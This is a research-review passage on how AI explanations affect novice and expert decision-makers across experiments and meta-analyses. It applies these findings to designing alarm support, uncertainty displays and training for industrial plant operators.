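*Painting the black box white* (Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues, 2022) offers evidence about trust. In the study, 25 cardiology residents and 19 specialists in Siena were asked to diagnose 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs). A simulated AI proposed diagnoses, 70% of which were correct. A cardiologist had written the explanations, and 40% of these were wrong or not fully relevant.

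The residents trusted AI significantly more at the end than at the start (adjusted p = 0.004), while the specialists' increase was not significant (p = 0.407). The two groups started with similar trust, but the residents ended with significantly more. People who rated the explanations highly tended to finish with more trust (correlation 0.71).

Cabitza and colleagues compared residents and specialists on trust and ratings of the explanations, but not on how much the explanations improved their diagnoses. The design could isolate that effect, because the readers gave one diagnosis after seeing the AI's advice and another after seeing its explanation. They asked about trust only at the beginning and end, so any change combines the effects of advice and explanation. Greater trust may have been reasonable for the residents, since the AI was more accurate than the average reader, but it doesn't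 show that they knew when to reject its advice.

### Tutors and people who had never taught

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, tested every condition needed to separate advice from explanation. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by recognising effort instead of talent. A GPT-4 model from 2023 supplied the advice, and the researchers chose the cases so that it was right 80% of the time. Participants judged 20 responses in each of five conditions:

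| Share of correct judgements | Tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Advice only | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Advice with written reasons | 72.6% | 74.8% |
| Advice with highlighted words | 70.7% | 76.2% |
| Advice with both | 72.9% | 76.8% |

The advice alone added 2.8 points for the non-tutors and 0.7 for the tutors. Explaining the advice added another 1.7 points for the non-tutors and 1.8 for the tutors, averaged over the three kinds of explanation. The novices therefore improved more because of the advice itself, and the explanations helped both groups about equally.

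Even these differences are uncertain. AI assistance improved accuracy overall, but its effect did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither kind of explanation significantly affected accuracy. Explanations did slow people down, from six or seven seconds per response with advice alone to about twelve with both kinds of explanation.

Neither group matched the AI's 80% accuracy in any condition. The non-tutors came closer because they followed the AI more often. With advice alone, they got 13% of cases wrong when the AI was right, compared with 21% for the tutors. When the AI was wrong, they repeated its mistake 76% of the time, compared with 66% for the tutors. Chen and colleagues describe this as overreliance by novices and underreliance by experts. But without AI, the tutors did no better than the non-tutors, so their training had not made them experts at this task. The tutors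 may have trusted their own judgement too much.

### What meta-analyses add

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, in the meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. A meta-analysis can also test moderators, which are features of a study that might change the size of an effect.

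People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Neither the presence of an explanation nor the type of participant had a significant effect. Whether the people or the AI did better alone was a much stronger predictor. The combination outperformed both when the people were better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

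One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss shows the pattern. In two of its tasks, the AI was 73% accurate:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the AI's help, people gained 14 points on the reviews, where they were weak, and 9 points on the birds, where they were strong. On the birds they also did better than the AI alone, but on the reviews they would have done better to follow the AI every time. Novice operators could similarly gain more than experts from an AI and still override its correct advice too often.

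*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzes the same body of work and suggests one reason why explanations had no clear average effect. When participants learned whether their decisions had been right, explanations were associated with better results than either people or AI achieved alone. Without that feedback, explanations were associated with worse results. Feedback may teach people which explanations to believe, though only experiments that deliberately vary feedback can confirm this. Operators often get such feedback late or not at all, for example when nobody tells them what the technician found in the strainer.

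More recently, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, gained less than other participants (p < 0.001).

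The crowdworker result does not necessarily contradict the idea that novices gain more, because the label describes how researchers recruited participants rather than what participants knew, and the comparison group can include students as well as professionals. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both findings as exploratory because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. The AI agents may also have made mistakes that the researchers did not catch in their checks of 30 papers at each stage.

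Neither meta-analysis shows whether novices or experts gain more from explanations. Both compare experiments that explained the AI's advice with separate experiments that did not, and the experiments with explanations may also have had better AI or easier tasks. Neither meta-analysis tests whether the effect of an explanation depends on expertise.

### The studies side by side

| Study | Who counted as expert | Advice-only condition | Outcome | Result |
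|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond: customer support | The most skilled and experienced agents | No explanations tested | Productivity | Newer and less-skilled agents gained more from advice |
| *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* | Lung-cancer specialists | No | Sensitivity of predictions | Specialists gained 15 points and others 13 from advice and explanation together |
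| Cartocci and colleagues: air traffic control | Professional controllers, mostly instructors | Yes | Workload, willingness to use the system and other reactions | No significant difference in the explanation's effect; performance not measured |
| Gaube and colleagues: X-rays | Radiologists | Yes | Agreement with correct advice | Explanation added 5.7 points for non-radiologists and 3.4 for radiologists; difference not tested |
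| Cabitza and colleagues: ECGs | Cardiology specialists | Yes, as a separate step | Trust and ratings of explanations | Trust rose significantly only among residents, after advice and explanation together |
| Chen and colleagues: tutoring | Trained tutors | Yes | Correct judgements | Explanation added about 1.7 points for non-tutors and 1.8 for tutors; not significant |

None of these studies tested people responding to alarms from an industrial process. Only the X-ray and tutoring studies report what explanations added to the decisions of both novices and experts, and neither shows a clear difference between them.

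### Why the results differ

#### Room for improvement

People who already make few mistakes have little to gain from explanations. The radiologists in the X-ray study agreed with 95% of the annotated advice labelled as coming from an AI, so even a perfect explanation could have raised that figure by only a few percentage points.

Comparing gains in percentage points can also favour one group. In the lung-cancer study, the specialists seem to have gained slightly more, at 15 points against 13 for the other doctors. But the specialists' share of missed cases fell from 32% to 17%, a reduction of 47%, while the other doctors' fell from 23% to 10%, a reduction of 57%, so the non-specialists gained more by that measure. With ten doctors in each group, neither comparison is reliable, but a plant should decide which measure matters to it before it runs a trial.

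Experts can gain a lot from explanations that reveal mistakes they still make, as the experienced factory workers at Siemens did from heatmaps. That experiment had no novices, so it doesn't show which group would have gained more.

#### The ability to spot errors

A person who can tell good advice from bad benefits from both following and rejecting it. A person who can't has to rely on habit, and the best habit depends on how often the AI is right. The tutoring results show how much this matters. If *a* is the share of advice that is right, the accuracy of each group with advice alone is

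tutors: 0.794*a* + 0.340(1 − *a*)

non-tutors: 0.866*a* + 0.245(1 − *a*).

The first number in each line is how often the group was correct when the AI was right, and the second is how often it was correct when the AI was wrong. When the AI is right 80% of the time, as in the study, the non-tutors do better. The two groups are equally accurate when the AI is right about 57% of the time, and below that the more sceptical tutors do better. People would probably change their habits if the AI erred more often, so the exact figure matters less than the pattern that scepticism helps more when the AI is less accurate. Where only 16% of alarms are true, as in the earlier example, an operator's scepticism could be an advantage.

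Domain knowledge helps people recognise errors. In the handwritten-digit experiment, Ford and Keane found that people had more trouble telling the AI's correct classifications from its wrong ones when the script was unfamiliar, even though every classification came with explanatory examples. They also cite work by Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf in which explanations raised trust among domain experts but not among non-experts. This may be because experts can combine an explanation with what they already know.

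#### The difficulty of the task

How much help an expert needs from an explanation may depend on how difficult the case is. On the hardest X-ray in the study by Gaube and colleagues, the arrows seemed to help the radiologists much more than on the other images, although one case is weak evidence. The air traffic controllers likewise thought AI support would be more useful for a conflict among several aircraft than for a simple conflict between two.

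Experiments with mostly routine cases will tend to show that experts gain little from explanations. An operator who has cleared a hundred blocked strainers may learn nothing from an explanation of the next one, but might learn a great deal from an explanation of a fault new to the plant. A comparison of novices and experts should include alarms for both routine and new faults and report the results separately.

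## When do explanations mislead operators, and what prevents it?

An explanation that helps on average can still mislead an operator about a particular alarm. The advice may be wrong while the explanation makes it plausible, the advice may be right while the explanation is wrong, or both may be right while the explanation leaves out part of the fault. The pump can illustrate all three:

| What goes wrong | In the pump case | What a novice could notice | What an expert could notice |
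|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice, plausible explanation | The flow transmitter has failed. The display reports a loss of cooling water and gives the low flow reading as the reason. | The motor still draws 40 amperes, but only a novice who knows to expect about 35 will see the problem | The same mismatch, from memory |
| Right advice, wrong explanation | The strainer is blocked and the display recommends the standby pump, but it attributes the alarm to the bearing temperature. | The bearing temperature is normal | The pressure drop across the strainer is high, which a bearing fault would not explain |
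| Correct but incomplete explanation | The strainer is blocked, as the display reports, but somebody has also left a valve half closed on the pipe that both pumps feed. | After the switch to the standby pump, the flow stops at 88 instead of returning to 100 | Before the switch, the discharge pressure is higher than a blocked strainer alone would leave it |

Operators may rely too much on wrong advice if its explanation is plausible, and too little on right advice if its explanation is wrong. In the second case, an expert may inspect the bearing, find nothing wrong and dismiss a real alarm, while a novice who follows the display's recommendation will start the right pump. With the incomplete explanation, both may stop too early, because a flow of 88 clears the alarm but leaves the reactor short of water.

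### A red box around the wrong chocolate bar

The clearest evidence on correct advice with wrong explanations comes from visual inspection. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) report two laboratory experiments with 30 people each, recruited through a university in Dresden. Participants had five seconds to decide whether a photographed mould of 81 chocolate bars contained a faulty one. Before each photograph, a message gave the AI's verdict. Participants in the advice-only condition saw just this message, while in the other condition a red box also marked the supposed fault.

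The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its errors. In 10% of the photographs, the mould was faulty and the AI's verdict was correct, but the box surrounded an intact bar. The second experiment used only small fractures, the hardest fault to see:

| Second experiment | Verdict only | Verdict and box |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, all photographs | 24.3% | 12.5% |
| Errors when the box marked the fault | 32.7% | 1.9% |
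| Errors when the box marked an intact bar | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Average time per photograph | 3.4 seconds | 2.2 seconds |

The boxes halved the overall error rate and sped up inspection, but errors nearly doubled when the box was in the wrong place. In the first experiment, which used easier faults, errors rose less, from 17.2% to 27.4%.

Eye tracking in the second experiment showed why. When the box marked an intact bar, participants spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould, compared with 2.6 seconds without a box. They looked at the actual fault in 54% of these photographs, compared with 75% without a box. Participants differed widely, though, and only a few almost stopped searching.

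Accepting the AI's verdict would have been correct for every one of these moulds. Many participants instead seem to have checked the marked bar, found it intact and concluded that the chocolate was fine, when the fault was elsewhere. The same habit helped when the AI raised a false alarm, because participants rejected it a second faster with a box than without one and made no more errors.

The figures also give a rough idea of how accurate a highlight has to be. A correct box reduced errors by 30.8 points and a misplaced one added 24.8. Boxes on faulty moulds therefore lower the error rate only if the share of misplaced ones is below

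30.8 / (30.8 + 24.8) = 55%.

In the water-plant attacks described earlier, the sensor with the largest error was the wrong one in 61% to 76% of detected cases. Operators would probably learn to ignore an attribution that was wrong so often, so the 55% figure is not a limit for real plants. But it does show that plant staff need to know how often the explanations are right, as well as how often the alarms are.

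More prominent marks may increase both the benefit and the harm. Müller and colleagues cite older radiology research in which, compared with broken outlines, full circles around suspected tumours made people better at finding tumours inside the circles but worse at finding those outside. They also cite a mammography study in which computer marks helped less able readers but made more able readers worse. An expert's usual search may therefore be better than the one a highlight encourages.

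### Birds and misleading reasons

Domain expertise protects people from some wrong explanations, but a convincing explanation can still lead experts to accept a wrong answer. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 136 people to identify 12 birds from photographs, first alone and then with an AI's answer and an explanation. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, report a further analysis with the same design and number of participants, so the two papers should count as one piece of evidence.

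A short identification test divided the participants into 83 experts, who averaged 84% on it, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%. Some participants read written reasons for the AI's answers, and others saw the three most similar photographs. Half of the answers were wrong, and half of the explanations did not fit the answer they came with. In one case, the AI correctly identified a Nashville warbler, but the photographs showed a painted bunting, a yellow-breasted chat and an American redstart.

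Across both kinds of explanation, the published figures work out to about 47% correct for the experts alone and 56% with the AI. The non-experts went from about 7% to 44%, still below the AI's own 50%. Wrong explanations also reduced the non-experts' accuracy more than the experts'. With photographs, the non-experts were 49% correct when the explanation matched the AI's answer and 37% correct when it did not. With written reasons, the figures were 49% and 43%. The experts did better than the AI even when the explanations were wrong.

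When the experts had identified a bird correctly and the AI then gave a wrong answer, they kept their own answer 57% of the time if the photographs did not fit the AI's answer, but only 29% of the time if all three photographs did. Three matching photographs of the wrong species have much the same effect as a low reading from a faulty transmitter, because they support the wrong answer without any visible contradiction. This pattern did not appear with the written reasons. Everyone saw some explanation, so the study can't show whether the experts would have been safer with none.

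Morrison and colleagues also varied how assertively the AI worded its explanations. Participants' comments suggest that both experts and non-experts wanted the tone to reflect how the AI behaves and how its advice affects the person deciding. For example, a pump display could use "the strainer is blocked" only when several readings agree, and "the strainer may be blocked" otherwise. But these comments do not show that such wording would prevent errors.

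The later analysis compared people who prefer to think in words with people who prefer images. When given written reasons, verbal thinkers were right 63.5% of the time if the reasons were correct and 51.0% if the reasons were wrong. Visual thinkers were right 50.0% and 44.0% of the time, respectively. This is too little evidence for assigning displays by thinking style, because the subgroups were small and Spitzer and colleagues tested 18 hypotheses, treating p-values up to 0.1 as noteworthy.

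A wrong explanation may also do harm after the alarm is over. *Don't be Fooled* (2024) reports an experiment with 160 people in which those who received correct advice with wrong explanations learned faulty reasoning and did worse at the task once the AI was removed. A novice who is correctly advised to start the standby pump, but wrongly told that the reason is a hot bearing, might learn the wrong rule for when to start it.

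All these experiments compared correct explanations with incorrect ones, but an attribution is often partly correct. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that such comparisons do not show how people's understanding changes as an explanation becomes gradually less correct.

### When trust does not track accuracy

*Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025) found a clear benefit and a possible danger from explanations in anomaly diagnosis, which is closer to alarm response than tasks involving birds or chocolate. The researchers assigned 30 people to work with an AI of high, medium or low accuracy. Each person had one session with explanations of the AI's recommendations and one without. The researchers measured how many anomalies people diagnosed correctly and how long each diagnosis took.

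People performed better with explanations and reported more trust, confidence in their answers and awareness of the situation. The AI's accuracy affected performance and confidence but had no significant effect on trust. If that holds more widely, an operator may trust a poor detector about as much as a good one, and explanations may raise trust in both. However, the study had only ten people at each level of accuracy, so it could easily have missed a real effect on trust. The overall improvement in performance also doesn't show whether the explanations helped people reject wrong recommendations or only accept right ones.

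### Deciding before seeing the advice

One remedy is to have operators judge the alarm themselves before they see the AI's diagnosis. They can then compare the two, and a disagreement gives them a reason to look again.

Several studies suggest that people overrely on AI less when they judge a case before seeing its recommendation. In an experiment on skin disease published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, people deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that even physicians did this, and that explanations written by a language model influenced them especially strongly when shown first. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that the physicians resisted wrong advice better than lay people did, but performed best with the AI's prediction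 alone. The explanation may therefore add to the pressure to agree.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) that compared ordinary explanations with three designs meant to make people think, one of which had them decide first. These designs reduced overreliance more than the explanations did, but people liked them less.

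People who decide before seeing an AI's suggestion can still reject good advice and accept bad advice, as an experiment by Spillner and colleagues shows. They asked 283 people recruited online to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, close to the AI's 73%. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong.

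The longer people had spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to change it, so deciding first may replace some overreliance with underreliance. The published analysis covers only people who decided first, so it can't show which effect was larger.

#### Explanations that nobody reads

Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction in one explanation, telling participants to choose the option that the data contradicted. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. They were not careless in general, since those who answered quickly were about as accurate as those who took longer. But the AI had agreed with the first choice of everyone who missed the instruction, so they had little reason to read on. Across all cases, people spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't.

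An alarm explanation is therefore least likely to correct a mistake that the operator and the AI share. If an operator already suspects a blocked strainer and the AI reports the same cause, the operator may never read the line about the normal motor current, which would have exposed the faulty transmitter. Anything that should stop the operator from acting belongs in the alarm message itself, not in an explanation the operator has to open.

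Longer, written explanations made people much more likely to change their minds, but not always for the better. Participants with no previous experience of AI switched to the AI's answer 77% of the time when it was right and 73% of the time when it was wrong. For those with experience, the figures were 51% and 37%. These percentages come from small subgroups that the researchers did not test statistically, but they are a reason not to rely on fluent text to help inexperienced users recognize when the AI is wrong.

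### Telling operators about a specific weakness

Another approach is to tell people in advance where the AI tends to fail. Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*. In two experiments, people supervised a changing process with the same kind of AI support, but only one group learned about a specific weakness of the system. That group performed better, particularly when the AI made an error. The groups did not differ in trust after working with the system.

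This evidence is among the most relevant to operators because the task was dynamic control and the second experiment made it more demanding. It also separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice. However, the explanation was unusual because it described the AI's general limits instead of its reasons for a particular output.

For the pump, a useful warning might read: "This model was not trained on operation below half load. At low load, check the motor current before acting." Unlike a general reminder that the AI can make mistakes, this tells the operator when to doubt the model and what to check. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that such guidance should help most when people and AI are good at different kinds of cases. That applies here because the operator can check the ammeter and the model can detect a slow drift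 across twenty sensors.

The work falls mainly on the engineers, who have to find the weaknesses and update the warnings whenever they retrain the model or replace an instrument. A warning also can't cover a weakness that nobody has discovered. Operators who have learned one exception might become less watchful for other errors, so it would be worth testing them with errors outside the stated weakness.

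### Showing uncertainty

Displaying how sure the AI is helps guard against misleading explanations only if the number distinguishes one alarm from another. A statement that the model is "90% accurate" is the same for every alarm, so it doesn't help the operator decide which alarms to check more carefully.

Making an AI's stated accuracy easier to understand doesn't seem to be enough. He, Buijsman and their co-authors used analogies to explain an AI's accuracy in a study of loan decisions, but this did not lead participants to rely on the AI appropriately. The researchers suspect that participants relied on it too little because they overestimated their own ability. The operators in the Swedish mine and paper mill also made little use of the model's past accuracy.

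An uncertainty estimate for each alarm would be more useful, provided engineers have checked it against what technicians found. If the display marks 40 alarms as "70% likely", about 28 should be real. Even a well-calibrated estimate would not have helped with the misplaced boxes, because the AI's verdict was right and only the location was wrong.

The explanation therefore needs its own uncertainty estimate. For example, software could compute the attribution with several reasonable choices of normal values. If the flow ranks first every time, the display could show it as the main contributor. If the top sensor changes with the choice, the display could read "cause unclear: check all pump readings". This would reveal an unstable ranking but miss an error that appears under every choice, and operators would have to search more widely whenever the cause is unclear.

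### Requiring a check before an action that is hard to undo

A plant can also require evidence before certain actions, without changing the explanation. An emergency shutdown might need this check, but starting the standby pump does not, because the operator can stop it again.

Suppose the AI recommends 100 shutdowns, of which 70 are necessary. A required check rejects 90% of the unnecessary ones and, by mistake, 10% of the necessary ones. It prevents 27 needless shutdowns and holds back seven that the plant needed. Ignoring the time the check takes, it is worthwhile only if

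loss from a withheld shutdown < 27/7 × loss from a needless one.

The limit is thus about four times the cost of a needless shutdown, and an overheated reactor could easily cost more, so a check should not be able to block a shutdown that protects people. A check suits actions that *remove* protection, such as bypassing an interlock or silencing an alarm for the rest of the shift, because a mistake in those actions leaves the plant unprotected.

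The check needs independent evidence. It should also continue after the corrective action, because a flow that stops at 88 may be the first sign that the valve is half closed.

A second person can make the check instead. The developers of a wildlife-identification tool told Spitzer and colleagues that in some organisations, junior biologists work with the AI and a senior colleague then reviews the result. The senior colleague may catch an error that a misleading explanation has hidden from the junior one, but nobody measured how often this happens. To avoid being misled too, the senior colleague needs to see the readings before the AI's explanation.

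### With one minute, or without a first judgement

The remedies place different demands on an operator. None of these experiments tested the remedies in an alarm flood, so the table below is inferred from how each remedy works.

| Remedy | Time it takes during the alarm | What a novice needs |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | Thinking time before any advice appears | Enough knowledge to form a judgement |
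| Warning about a specific weakness | Almost none if learned beforehand | A way to recognise the situation, and a reading to check |
| Uncertainty for each alarm | A glance | An instruction for each level, such as "check the motor current first" |
| Check before a hard-to-undo action | As long as it takes to find the reading | The reading's name and its expected value |

A warning learned in training is the most likely to still work under time pressure, and it is the only one of the four with evidence from a more demanding control task. Deciding first is the least likely, because an operator who faces ten alarms in ten minutes and spends 20 seconds on a first judgement of each uses up a third of the time available. Adding more explanation does not solve this, because *Decision control and explanations in human-AI collaboration* found that explanations can also make a task more complex. In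 the same experiments, letting users adjust the AI's recommendations raised their trust and compliance, which would be a drawback whenever the recommendation is wrong.

Novices also have difficulty with deciding first, because they may have no judgement of their own to compare with the AI's. In the bird study, non-experts had to answer before seeing the advice, and about 7% of their answers were correct. When the AI disagreed with them, they had almost no basis for knowing which answer to doubt.

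A display could prompt a novice for an observation instead of a diagnosis. When the low-flow alarm sounds, it might prompt the novice to enter whether the motor current is near 40 amperes or near 35, and show the AI's diagnosis only after the novice answers. A novice can read an ammeter without knowing what a blocked strainer does. If the answer is 40 and the AI then reports a loss of cooling water, the display can point out the contradiction and recommend a call to the instrument technician. Engineers would have to choose the right reading for each alarm in advance, so the method would work only for faults they had foreseen, such as a failed transmitter.

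## How should support change as an operator gains experience?

A plant can handle differences in experience by giving every operator the same display, putting extra material in layers that operators open themselves, or having software estimate each operator's expertise and adapt the display.

A single display for all operators is the easiest to maintain, and colleagues can look at the same information when they discuss an alarm. But if it shows every step, experts lose time reading what they already know (the expertise reversal effect), and if it omits the steps, a novice on a night shift may have nowhere to find them.

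Layered support avoids this choice by keeping the first screen short and putting the rest one tap away, so nobody has to estimate an operator's expertise. However, a novice has to realise that the extra help is worth opening, and people often skip explanations when the AI agrees with them.

An adaptive display automatically opens the right layer if it estimates the operator's experience correctly. It can also confuse operators by moving readings from where they last found them. If several people share a console, the software must also identify which of them is looking at it.

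### Two first screens for one alarm

Suppose the pump's flow has fallen to 78, the motor current to 35 amperes, and the pressure drop across the strainer has risen from 0.2 to 0.6 bar. The two first screens might look like this:

| Information | Novice's first screen | Expert's first screen |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | "Cooling-water flow is low: 78, normally 100." | "Flow 78 (100)" |
| Evidence | "Motor current is 35 amperes. It would be 40 if only the flow transmitter had failed." | Flow, current and pressure drop on one chart, with their normal values |
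| Cause | "The strainer is probably blocked." | "Blocked strainer likely, transmitter fault unlikely" |
| Action | "Start the standby pump. Then send someone to clean the strainer." | Under "Steps" |
| Sign of success | "Flow returns to about 100." | Under "Steps" |
| Detector's record | Under "How reliable is this?" | "7 of the last 40 AI alarms on this pump were real" |
| Anything that rules out the usual action | "Standby pump out for repair. Call the supervisor." | "Standby pump out for repair" |

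Both operators can access every fact, and one button switches between the screens. The last row appears on both screens because the information in it could stop the operator from acting. Equipment names and codes should be the same on both screens, so that a novice in the field and an expert in the control room can discuss the same pump over the radio.

### When the software misjudges the operator

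In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant that adapted its answers to the user's expertise. The participants used a company's customer-data software at work. They had ten minutes to answer each of two sets of eight questions from its certification exams, using the ordinary assistant for one set and the adapted version for the other. The adapted version gave novices plain language, examples and step-by-step directions, and gave experts short answers with more technical terms.

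Three of the 16 participants were experts who never used the assistant, so the analysis covers 13 people. On questions where they consulted it, the average scores were:

| Group | Ordinary assistant | Adapted assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Five novices | 49.2% | 56.0% |
| Four intermediates | 56.3% | 51.3% |
| Four experts | 68.3% | 74.2% |

The novices gained about half a question each on sets of at most eight, which is too little to show that adapting the answers helped. Participants found the adapted assistant slightly more mentally demanding and frustrating, and the researchers suspect that its longer, slower answers overwhelmed novices who were short of time. When four of the novices later compared pairs of answers without time pressure, they found the adapted one more helpful 79% of the time. A novice operator might likewise value a full explanation after an alarm but struggle to use it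 during one.

#### Why a novice can sound like an expert

Li and colleagues set each person's level from their stated role and experience, but also wanted to know whether software could infer it from the person's questions. In 1,198 earlier questions from intermediate and expert users, experts wrote longer sentences and used more technical terms than intermediate users. The researchers expected novices to write shorter sentences with fewer technical terms.

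In the exam, the novices' questions were nearly twice as long as the experts' and contained more technical terms. A language model that estimated expertise from the wording also rated the novices higher. The novices had copied much of the exam's wording, probably because they didn't know how to break the problem down. Software that relied on these signs would have given them the short, technical answers meant for experts.

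The same could happen in a control room. A novice who pastes the full alarm text, including equipment codes, into a chat assistant will sound more expert than a veteran who types "strainer again?"

Behaviour may be a better guide to an operator's expertise than wording. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) found in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* that experts broke tasks into parts and questioned the AI's output more often than novices did. They suggest that software could use such signs to adapt its support. But some of their experts handed nearly everything to the AI and would have looked like novices, because behaviour shows how someone is working at the moment, which may not reflect what they know.

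#### The cost of each mistake

Hiding the steps from a novice is usually worse than showing them to an expert. Suppose the first mistake costs two minutes of searching and the second costs ten seconds of reading. If *p* is the probability that the operator is a novice, the novice's screen is the better choice when

10 × (1 − *p*) < 120 × *p*, so *p* > 10/130, or about 8%.

The software should therefore show the expert's screen only if the estimated probability that the operator is an expert is at least 92%. Few estimates based on the operator's wording could justify that much confidence. During an alarm flood, ten seconds may be a sixth of the time available for an alarm, which strengthens the case for letting experts switch screens themselves.

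A single estimate of an operator's experience would also be too coarse, because someone may know the cooling system well but have just started on the boiler. The safest design is probably a layered display whose first screen depends on the operator's training record for that equipment, with a button to override it. Nobody has compared the three designs in a trial with operators handling alarms, so this recommendation is based on the consequences of error.

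### Does guidance teach?

Support can change with experience only if operators learn while using it. People can perform well with guidance but learn little, because they can follow each step without working out why it is right.

In *Let people fail!*, Matarese, Rea and colleagues (2024) expected an AI that explained itself to help beginners learn to run a simulated nuclear power plant. Participants had 30 minutes to discover the goal and the rules by trying 12 actions, such as moving the control rods or adding water to the steam generator. Twenty-two could ask a computer what it would do and why, another 22 could ask a humanoid robot the same questions, and 11 worked alone. Everyone then ran the plant for ten minutes and took a test.

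The people who had worked alone scored higher on the test than three of the four assisted groups (each group had either the computer or the robot, giving one of two kinds of explanation). Their advantage came mainly from questions that described a state of the plant and asked what an action would do. In training, they had taken more actions and caused more faults. Matarese and colleagues think exploring freely helped them learn, whereas the assisted participants often followed the AI's suggestions uncritically.

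The experiment can't show that the explanations caused the difference. It had no advice-only condition, and asking questions used up part of the 30 minutes, so people working alone got more practice. The computer group also took part in Germany and the others in Italy. The self-taught group did better only on the test, not when running the plant. Still, the result is a good reason to let novices make mistakes in a simulator before giving them advice, since the same mistakes in a real plant could damage the reactor.

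#### Explaining the likely mistake

The content of an explanation may affect how much people learn from it. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary explanations with ones that address the choice a person would probably have made. In an online experiment, 628 people chose exercises for fictional characters. One character, aged 62, wanted to build muscle and become more flexible, and the AI suggested pilates. The ordinary explanation listed all the benefits of pilates, while the contrastive one named resistance training as the choice many people would make and explained only why pilates was better for flexibility.

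To produce the contrast, one model recommends an exercise and another, trained on earlier human decisions, predicts the choice people usually make. Software identifies the factors on which the two differ, and a language model describes them.

Contrastive explanations improved people's later unaided decisions significantly more than ordinary explanations did, without making their assisted decisions less accurate. People learned about as much when they chose first and the AI then responded, but they felt less competent and less in control. Explanations that used a randomly chosen alternative seemed to work less well than those that used a predicted one, although the difference was only marginally significant.

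For the pump, a contrastive explanation might read: "Many operators suspect the transmitter because it has failed before. But the motor current has fallen too, which a transmitter fault would not cause." A plant could find the common mistakes by recording what novices do in simulator sessions.

In the reactor task, participants who received contrastive explanations learned no more than those who received ordinary ones. That study had only about 11 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a benefit. The larger experiment measured only short-term learning, so neither study shows what an operator would remember months later.

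### Withdrawing guidance as the operator improves

Fading means withdrawing guidance in stages as the operator's unaided performance improves. Correct actions taken with guidance would not measure this improvement, since a novice who follows the instruction "start the standby pump" will act correctly whenever the display is correct. Years in the job wouldn't measure it either, because an operator may go years without meeting a particular fault.

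A rule for the pump alarm might be:

1. The novice handles 20 alarms in a simulator without guidance, spread over several weeks. They include blocked strainers, half-closed valves and faulty transmitters in an unpredictable order.
2. If the novice takes the right action in at least 18, the steps move behind a button. The evidence stays on the first screen.
3. Every three months, the operator handles five more without guidance. If fewer than four are right, the steps return.

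These thresholds are invented. If alarms are independent, an operator who is right 95% of the time has a 92% chance of passing the first test, and one who is right 70% of the time has a 4% chance. At ten minutes an alarm, the test takes a little over three hours. The quarterly check would catch an operator who has slipped to 70% only 47% of the time, so where lost skill is a concern, a plant should test more often or include more alarms in each check.

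Passing a test should reduce an operator's guidance only for the faults it covered. Everyone should keep the guidance for rare, dangerous alarms. Warnings about a specific weakness in the model should stay too, since an operator can be skilled with the pump without knowing what was missing from the training data.

### Does help erode the skills of experts?

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation can remove the practice people need to take over when it fails. Operators spend most days watching a process that runs itself, so their skills fade and their knowledge becomes harder to recall. When something unusual happens, they need more skill than normal. The first operators of an automated plant can draw on years of manual control, but their successors may have no such experience. By this argument, operators of the most reliable systems need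 the most training.

Buçinca and colleagues cite a case that fits this closely. A firm used a system to manage its fixed assets for years, and the decline in its accountants' skills became apparent only after it stopped using the system. Evidence on AI is more mixed, and the most direct evidence comes from medicine.

#### Colonoscopies with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, and an AI system can mark suspicious areas on the screen. A study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results for colonoscopies done without AI. In the three months before the system arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4%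 of 648 procedures.

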